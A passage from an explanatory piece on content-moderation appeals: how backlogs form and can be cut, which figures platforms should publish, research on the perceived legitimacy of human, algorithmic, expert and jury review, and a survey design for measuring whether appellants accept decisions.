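Published times can also make a process look quicker than it is. If nine appeals take a day each and the tenth takes 91 days, the median is one day and the average is ten. Facebook's figure of 9.2 hours can also understate delays because Meta measures only the time to its first action on a report. If a report concerns two posts and Meta deals with one in 24 hours and the other in seven days, it records 24 hours. Most such figures cover only finished cases, so they look faster when reviewers take the easy appeals first and leave the hard ones waiting.

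### How backlogs form

If a platform receives 10,000 appeals a day and its reviewers can decide 9,000, the queue grows by 1,000 a day. After 30 days, 30,000 appeals are waiting, and someone who joins the back of the queue waits about 3.3 days (30,000 / 9,000). After a year the wait is more than 40 days, although the daily shortfall is still 1,000 appeals.

The queue shrinks only if reviewers can decide more appeals than arrive. If arrivals fell to the 9,000 a day that reviewers can decide, the queue would stop growing but stay at 30,000, and every new appellant would still wait more than three days.

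Queues form even where there is enough capacity on average, because staff can't use a quiet Monday's spare hours on a busy Thursday. Investigators are especially exposed to this, since there are few of them and their cases vary a lot in length. In the simplest queueing model, with one investigator and random arrivals, the average wait before a case starts is

average time per case × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the investigator is busy. If a case takes a day on average, the wait is four days when the investigator is busy 80% of the time, nine days at 90% and 19 days at 95%. A manager who sees an idle investigator as waste will therefore create long delays. Bigger teams do better at the same workload, because any free member can take the next case.

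### Ways to shorten the queue

The table starts with the 30,000 waiting appeals, 10,000 new appeals a day and capacity to decide 9,000 a day. It assumes that each reviewer decides 200 a day.

| Remedy | Example | What happens to the queue | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority lane | The 1,000 most urgent appeals a day go first | It still grows by 1,000 a day, and everyone else waits 3.75 days | Less urgent appellants pay for it |
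| Early correction | The platform quickly grants the 15% of appeals that involve obvious mistakes | It clears in 51 days | Some violators get through |
| More reviewers | The platform adds ten | It clears in 30 days | Wages, and time to train them |
| Fewer flags | Sanctions fall by 20%, and appeals fall in proportion | It clears in 30 days | More missed violations |

A priority lane can greatly reduce the harm from waiting, even though it doesn't shorten the queue. Reviewers should take appeals in order of daily harm divided by review time, highest first. If the suspension of Joana's shop does her 10 units of harm a day and takes ten minutes to review, it ranks equally with a post removal that does the post's owner 1 unit of harm a day and takes one minute. The platform also needs a maximum wait, or a steady supply of urgent cases could keep a minor one in the queue indefinitely.

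Early correction is the best place to start because it needs few extra staff and users get their posts back sooner. It helps most when one fault has affected many people. If a bug closes 60,000 accounts and half of the owners appeal, reviewers would need more than three days to handle the appeals one at a time, even if they did nothing else. Someone who finds the bug can restore all 60,000 accounts together, including those whose owners never appealed.

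Hiring has the most predictable effect, provided the new reviewers are as good as the old ones. Fifty reviewers are enough to keep up with 10,000 appeals a day, and 55 clear the backlog in a month. If the platform then lets the extra five go, the next busy week will start another queue.

Flagging less is the only one of the four remedies that prevents innocent people from being sanctioned. A platform that raises its cut-off drops its least certain sanctions, which probably attract more than their share of successful appeals, so appeals might fall faster than sanctions. The review band gives a similar reason to send reviewers fewer cases when they are busy. But the platform will also miss more violations, which may be acceptable for doubtful spam and is much less so for threats.

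Managers may prefer a fifth option, making reviewers work faster. Cutting the time per appeal by a tenth would raise capacity from 9,000 to 10,000 and stop the queue growing. But if reviewers save that time by rejecting appeals they haven't read properly, both the waiting time and the reversal rate will fall. The published figures would then make the platform look faster and more accurate, even though it was correcting fewer of its mistakes.

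### Figures an organisation should publish

The figures should let an outsider notice that kind of false improvement.

| Figure | Detail needed |
|---|---|
| Sanctions | Totals for each rule, language and type of sanction, and how many users could appeal |
| Appeals and reversals | Results for sanctions imposed in the same period, with the reason for each reversal: original mistake, new evidence, changed rule or goodwill |
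| Error rate | An estimate from a random sample of all sanctions, with its margin of error and a note of who judged them |
| Missed violations | Cases the organisation first left alone and then sanctioned after a report |
| Target | The error rate it aims for, with the date it set the target |
| Time | The median and the slowest 10%, from the appeal to the day the sanction ends |
| Queue | Appeals waiting, the age of the oldest, and the numbers arriving and decided each day |

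The random sample is the most valuable item, and it doesn't take much reviewer time. If reviewers recheck 1,000 sanctions and find 50 mistakes, the error rate is 5%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. Doing this for 20 rules takes 20,000 reviews, a little over two days' work for the reviewers in the queue example. It would take longer if they spent more time on each case, as they should.

Agarwal and colleagues consider the target the substantive addition, because companies already hold most of the other numbers. They acknowledge that a company may choose a target it is certain to meet, so they would require it to publish the figure it uses internally to set goals and to explain any change.

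Regulators also need to check that companies fill in the forms correctly. For the second half of 2025, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported accuracy by country, although the template asks for it by language. YouTube also provided a link to a PDF instead of its user numbers. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that software should check every report against the template before publication, which would catch both problems.

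## Testing whether people accept the outcome

The figures in that table don't show whether Joana accepted the platform's answer. Perceived legitimacy is how far people accept that a body is entitled to decide, and the only way to measure it is to ask them. People can accept a body's authority and still disagree with its decision. Joana might think that a reviewer misread her caption but accept that somebody has to make these decisions and that the reviewer handled her case properly.

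### Acceptance and whether a body deserves it

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes descriptive legitimacy (whether people accept an authority) from normative legitimacy (whether its power is justified). Either can exist without the other. The man who posted a bullseye over a journalist's face may never accept his ban, but that is no reason to think it was wrong. Joana had only replaced a queen bee, so her suspension was unjustified, but she might accept it if the platform upheld it in a kind, well-written letter.

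Acceptance still has practical value. Pan and colleagues cite research on courts that found people cooperate more with institutions they regard as legitimate, even over decisions they dislike. After the US Supreme Court settled the disputed 2000 presidential election, compliance was swift and the court's standing did not measurably suffer. Political scientists call this goodwill towards an institution "diffuse support", as opposed to support for a particular ruling.

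A company may find it harder to build such a reserve than a court does. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that platforms that copy courts by using written rules, appeals and reasoned opinions can persuade people that they moderate fairly without persuading them that a private company should hold so much power over speech. A survey limited to the question "Was your appeal fair?" will miss objections to the company's power.

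### What procedural justice research predicts

Procedural justice research asks why people accept decisions that go against them. Tom Tyler, a professor of law and psychology, and others in the field argue that people care how an authority treats them as well as whether they win. Four features of that treatment matter for appeals:

- voice, or the chance to give one's side before the decision;
- neutrality, or the same rule for everyone and no personal interest in the result;
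- respect, or courteous treatment that takes the person seriously;
- reasons that the person can follow.

Joana would have voice if someone read what she wrote in a text box, and she would have reasons if the reply mentioned bees. If she still lost, the theory predicts that she would accept the refusal more readily than one that arrived within minutes and said only "violence and incitement".

The theory has limits, which its founders recognise. According to Pan and colleagues, Tyler observed that a plurality of people judge legitimacy by whether they got the outcome they wanted. People may also value voice because they think it will help them win. People usually prefer a human reviewer to an algorithmic one, and *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that this is because a person seems easier to influence.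 In its online study, participants with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people who like control may also care more about respect.

### Contractors, algorithms, experts and juries

Pan and colleagues tested four ways of moderating Facebook. They recruited US users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and kept 93 responses after checking that people had paid attention. Each participant saw four real posts on subjects such as racism or vaccination. The researchers chose at random whether to say that each post had stayed up or come down, and whether a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users had decided. They told participants only afterwards that the decisions were invented.

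After each decision, participants rated the process on five statements, such as that it can be trusted and that Facebook should keep using it. Total scores could range from 5 to 25. Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 higher than juries. They also scored 1.0 point higher than contractors, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers had expected juries to score highest.

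They also asked participants to compare the four directly. Some people named more than one process.

| Process | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

Half of the participants thought the algorithm was the most impartial, but a third trusted it least, often because they doubted it could understand context. Software can therefore look popular or unpopular depending on whether a survey question is about impartiality or trust. This may partly explain why earlier studies conflict. *SoK* (2022), a review of research on content moderation, cites one study in which users thought algorithmic moderation was more transparent and less biased than human moderation, and another in which users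 thought human moderation was fairer and less biased. But both studies measured perceived bias, so wording can't be the whole explanation.

Few participants gave independence as a reason for trusting anyone, even though some outside bodies take care to protect it by separating their funding from their rulings. Only 8% of those who chose the expert panel as the most impartial process mentioned independence, while more people mentioned training and knowledge. Of all participants, 42% said in some form that groups are more trustworthy or impartial than individuals. In borderline cases, however, people may accept a panel's decision more readily without getting a much better one. In the earlier calculation, a panel of three reviewers gave two identical posts different results almost as often as a single reviewer did.

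### How much depends on agreeing with the result

Pan and colleagues also asked whether each participant thought the post should have come down. The score rose by about 1.9 points for each step on a five-point scale of agreement with the decision, or about 7.4 points from one end to the other. Replacing an algorithm with an expert panel raised the score about as much as one step of agreement. Agreement alone accounted for 27% of the variation in scores.

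The study probably overstates how much agreement matters for ordinary posts, because it used nine posts chosen from 58 for the strong disagreement they caused. One of the five statements is also about whether the participant is satisfied with how the process handled the decision, which is close to whether they agree with it. However, separate analyses of the five statements gave results consistent with the total, so this statement alone didn't produce the effect.

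The researchers found no sign that a good process helps most with people who dislike the result, which is the more important question for an appeals team. Agreement with the decision affected ratings about equally under all four processes, so the expert panel's advantage was roughly the same among people who agreed and people who didn't. On these estimates, someone who strongly disagreed with an expert panel would still rate it 5.6 points lower than someone who strongly agreed with an algorithm would rate the algorithm. The study therefore gives platforms no evidence that a better process will reconcile people to losing, although with 93 participants it could easily have missed a modest effect.

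### Explanations, human checks and the right to appeal

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, removed the effect of winning by using the same bad outcome throughout. Their 267 participants read about Kim, whose online application for a bank loan was rejected. The story's 24 versions varied in whether the bank explained the decision, whether an employee checked cases in which the software had low confidence, whether and how Kim could appeal, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

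The researchers report effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor explains after excluding variation explained by the other factors. Values of 0.14 or more conventionally count as large.

Explanations had an effect of 0.22 on informational fairness, which is how well participants thought the bank had informed Kim. The right to appeal had an effect of 0.14 on procedural fairness, which covers matters such as voice, consistency and bias. The employee's check had no detectable effect on procedural fairness, and the data were about seven times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. These findings held whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

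People may still care about human involvement. In their written comments, 75 participants asked for more of it, including some whose version already had an employee checking doubtful cases. Yurrita and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments with conflicting results on whether people find a mix of software and human judgment fairer than software alone. A check on low-confidence cases, like the review band, is invisible to most of the people it might help, and Kim couldn't tell whether anyone had looked at the application.

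The researchers tested two kinds of appeal. In one, Kim could object and add information, and the same system would decide again. In the other, a different person would decide again using the original information. Participants rated the two about equally on procedural fairness, although an exploratory analysis suggested that they thought the human reviewer more ethical. No version combined new information with a new human reviewer, as Joana's appeal would need to.

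Both kinds left participants doubtful that Kim had much say. The table gives average ratings on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Rating | No appeal | Add information, same system | Different person, same information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim had a voice | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim could influence the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

One of the seven questions on procedural fairness also inflates the overall effect of the right to appeal. The question is, in effect, whether Kim could get the decision corrected, and participants who had just read that Kim could appeal naturally said yes. The effect on that question was 0.46, by far the largest. If that answer alone rose by two points, the seven-question average would rise by almost 0.3 even if the other six answers stayed the same.

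The results were more discouraging in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020), which compared several appeal designs with no appeal at all in a large online experiment about unfavourable social media decisions. None of the designs improved how fair, accountable or trustworthy people thought the decision was, or how much control they felt they had.

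Several differences between the two studies could explain this. A bank loan has fairly clear criteria, whereas people often reject a platform's rules themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people used their written appeals to object to the decision, but also to automation, inconsistency and the whole purpose of moderating content. A reviewer can't resolve those broader objections by restoring one post. The questions also differed, and having an appeal doesn't automatically raise ratings on a general question about fairness. On balance, there is strong evidence that an appeal makes a decision seem correctable, but only weak evidence that it makes people accept a social media sanction.

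Lyons and co-authors (2022) ran an experiment comparing types of review for algorithmic decisions. Yurrita and colleagues point out that comparing types of appeal with one another doesn't show whether offering an appeal makes the original decision seem fairer. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) examines how the make-up of the decision-maker affects fairness ratings, with attention to ability, benevolence and integrity. This refinement is useful because human reviewers can differ in expertise and in how much time they have for each case.

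### Whether people with something to lose would answer differently

Participants in the experiments by Pan's and Yurrita's teams had nothing at stake. They spent about 15 minutes on the task in Pan's experiment and under eight in Yurrita's. Yurrita and colleagues used a fictional applicant so that participants' feelings about their own results would not outweigh everything else. Pan and colleagues defend asking bystanders on the grounds that public attitudes sustain an institution and that most users never have a moderation dispute. Those are fair reasons for a study of whether the public will accept the Oversight Board, but an appeals team needs to know what its appellants think.

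Showing each person several options can also exaggerate the differences between the options. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran three experiments on ways of explaining an algorithm's decision. The style of explanation mattered mainly when the same person saw several styles. People who repeatedly saw one style reacted to the case instead. Pan's participants each saw all four processes, so they could notice that an expert panel sounded better than an algorithm. Joana will see only the process her platform uses, so the gap may be much smaller for her. Yurrita and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each person only one version of the loan story.

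A real stake could change the results in either direction. Anger at losing an account could outweigh any credit for a courteous reply. But a real appellant also experiences things that a short story leaves out, such as six months with "results withheld" on a transcript, so bad treatment could matter more to them than to someone in an experiment.

There is little evidence from people who have faced real decisions. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of censored Arabic posts on Facebook, notes that frustration and lack of acceptance are common among users whose content has been moderated, but that little is known about how users understand and accept algorithmic decisions. In *Contestability For Content Moderation* (2021), Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues worked with participants to design better ways of contesting decisions. Their paper opens with the case of Lance Brown Eyes, whom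 Facebook had suspended. He had a good idea of why, because the company had a "real name" policy, but knowing the reason is unlikely to have made him accept the suspension.

*Contestability on the Margins* comes closest to the experience of people disputing benefits decisions. It reports what people in the United States and India said about public services, from the first application to the appeal. Participants needed an explanation to contest a refusal, but an explanation wasn't enough, because some feared the consequences of complaining and others lacked legal knowledge. An explanation that scores well in an experiment may therefore do little to help a claimant who is afraid to complain.

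No published survey seems to follow people with real automated sanctions through an appeal and report winners and losers separately. The comments that users sent to the Oversight Board can't fill this gap because they are self-selected. For now, an organisation will have to find out for itself whether its appellants accept its decisions.

### The argument that weak appeals produce false acceptance

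If people view a decision more favourably merely because they can appeal, an organisation can gain their acceptance without correcting any errors. Yurrita's participants rated the procedure as fairer even though they didn't know whether anyone had ever won an appeal at Kim's bank. A bank that refused every appeal might get the same improvement in ratings, at least until customers told one another about their refusals.

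An internal appeal that persuades people to accept wrong decisions could harm them. Suppose a platform wrongly suspends 1,000 people and offers no internal appeal. A hundred of them go to an outside body, which gets 60 accounts restored. The platform then adds an appeal that its staff always refuse. If 30 of the 100 find the refusal convincing and give up, the outside body receives 70 cases and, at the same rate, gets 42 accounts restored. Eighteen more innocent people stay suspended, even though the platform's survey results improve.

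Familiar procedures may also reassure people. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analyses policy submissions on contesting algorithmic decisions and finds that most recommend procedures already used for human decisions, such as complaints processes, ombudsmen and human review. Few address whether those procedures suit decisions made by software. People who see a reviewer's name on a letter may likewise assume that the reviewer could have changed the decision.

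The experiments also suggest that people are less gullible than this argument requires. Vaccaro's appeal designs didn't improve participants' opinions, and Yurrita's participants still thought Kim had little influence. The danger is probably greatest where people can't find out how often appeals succeed.

Defenders of weak appeals reply that even these appeals leave a record others can use. Vaccaro's appellants complained about rules and inconsistency, and a company that read such complaints could learn about faults that don't show up in its accuracy figures. Settlement bodies can't bind platforms, but if users hadn't complained to them, nobody outside Meta would know how rarely the company supplies the content in suspension disputes.

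That is a good reply when outsiders can see the record. But in Robodebt, the tribunal's rulings against averaging put almost no pressure on the department while they stayed private. Appeals that never succeed are even weaker evidence, because they produce no reversals to count.

A weak appeal does more harm if it delays a stronger one. A worthless internal appeal does little harm to Joana if she knows she can skip it. It could delay a student's case by months, because the OIA normally takes complaints only after the university's own procedure has ended. A weak appeal is defensible if the organisation publishes the results, tells people what the reviewer can't change, and lets them take their case elsewhere without waiting. Otherwise it may be worse than having no appeal.

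### A test plan: whom to ask and when

An organisation that surveys only people who finished an appeal will miss those who gave up. It should draw random samples at four points.

| When | Whom to ask | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| A few days after the sanction | Everyone sanctioned, whether or not they appeal | The views of people who don't appeal, and their reasons |
| After an appeal arrives, before the result | Appellants | Opinions of the notice and form that winning or losing can't have influenced |
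| Within a week of the result | Winners and losers | Reactions to the decision and the reasons given |
| Three months later | The same winners and losers | Whether the reaction lasts, and what people did next |

A survey should sample sanctioned users separately from people whose reports the platform rejected, because the two groups have lost different things. The invitation should go to an email address that users can open without their platform account. It should also promise that reviewers won't see the answers, because suspended users who think criticism could hurt their next appeal will withhold it.

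The five statements Pan and colleagues used are a sensible core for the survey, with "Facebook" replaced by the organisation's name. They cover satisfaction with how the process handled the decision, trust in the process, its fairness and impartiality, whether the organisation should keep using it, and whether it should have the authority to decide. The survey should also include Yurrita's questions about voice and influence. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) is another possible source of questions. The organisation should also ask "Do you agree with the decision?" and "Do you accept it?", and report the answers separately.

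Many people won't reply. If 20% of refused appellants answer and 40% of those say they accept the decision, the share of all refused appellants who accept it could be anywhere from 8% to 88%. Choosing, say, 100 non-respondents at random, making a serious effort to reach them by phone and paying them for their time helps more than sending everyone more reminders.

### Separating the process from the result

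Suppose 90% of appellants who win accept the outcome and 30% of those who lose do. If 30% of appellants win, overall acceptance is 48%. If 50% win, it is 60%, even though the acceptance rate within each group is the same. The organisation should therefore publish any combined figure together with the separate rates for winners and losers.

Comparing losers under the old process with losers under the new one is better, but it can still mislead because the new process may change who loses. Suppose 700 of 1,000 appellants lose. Of these, 100 have strong cases, and 10% of them accept the refusal. Among the other 600, 30% accept it, so the overall rate among losers is 27%. The platform then adds a text box, and the 100 people with strong cases win. Acceptance among the remaining losers is 30%. The text box has done a lot of good, but the rate rose only because those 100 people are no longer counted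 among the losers.

The clearest test changes something only after the reviewer has decided. The organisation could randomly choose half of its refused appellants to receive a short phone call from the reviewer as well as the usual written reasons. The call can't affect the decision, so a difference in acceptance between the two groups would be due to the call. About 360 survey replies per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 30% to 40%. If one person in five replies, the organisation would need to invite about 1,800 people per group. Everyone must still receive the reasons that the law requires, so the test should only add to them.

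When a change can affect who wins an appeal, as the text box can, the organisation should assign appellants to the old or new form at random and compare everyone in the two groups, including those who won. This comparison measures the change's total effect, but it can't fully separate the effect of better treatment from that of more successful appeals, and a report on the test should state this limit.

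### Checking for false acceptance

Acceptance is suspect if it depends on a mistaken belief about the reviewer's power. Researchers can use the survey to ask people what share of appeals they think succeed, then compare the answers with the real figure. They can also tell a random half of the refused appellants the real figure before asking both halves whether they accept the decision. If 45% of those who weren't told accept it, compared with 25% of those told that only 1% of appeals succeed, about 20 percentage points of acceptance depended on not knowing the figure.

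A second check uses the random audit that the organisation should already be doing. Suppose experts re-examine the cases of 400 refused appellants who answered the survey, and find that 40 of the refusals were wrong. If 35% of each group, the wrongly refused and the rightly refused, accept the decision, the letters are equally persuasive whether or not the refusal was correct. The figure for the 40 wrongly refused people could be off by about 15 percentage points because the group is so small, so the organisation would need to repeat the exercise before drawing a firm conclusion. It should also restore those 40 accounts immediately, whatever their owners said in the survey.

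### What people do afterwards

People don't always behave as their survey answers suggest, so the organisation should also track behaviour, though each kind of behaviour has more than one explanation.

| Behaviour after a refusal | What acceptance would predict | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Going to an outside body or court | Less of it | People don't know the route, can't afford it or fear trouble |
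| Breaking the same rule again | Less of it | They post less, or have learned to evade the software |
| Opening a replacement account | Less of it | The platform has become worse at finding such accounts |
| Paying a fine promptly | More of it | The discount for early payment |
| Leaving the service | Less of it | There is nowhere else to go |

Whether people leave is a useful sign of acceptance for a photo-sharing app, but it is nearly useless for a benefits agency, because claimants can't go elsewhere. Repeat violations can also mislead if the software makes the same mistake twice. For example, a beekeeper wrongly sanctioned for a post about a queen would count as a repeat offender if the software wrongly flagged another such post. The organisation should have a person recheck a sample of the supposed repeats.

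Silence after a refused appeal is easily mistaken for acceptance, but a simple experiment can check whether people have accepted the decision. The organisation should tell everyone whose appeal is refused about the outside body. It can then give a random half of them a link that opens the outside body's form with the case number already filled in. If 1% of those without the link file a complaint and 6% of those with it do, at least one in twenty of the people who would otherwise have stayed silent had not accepted the decision.
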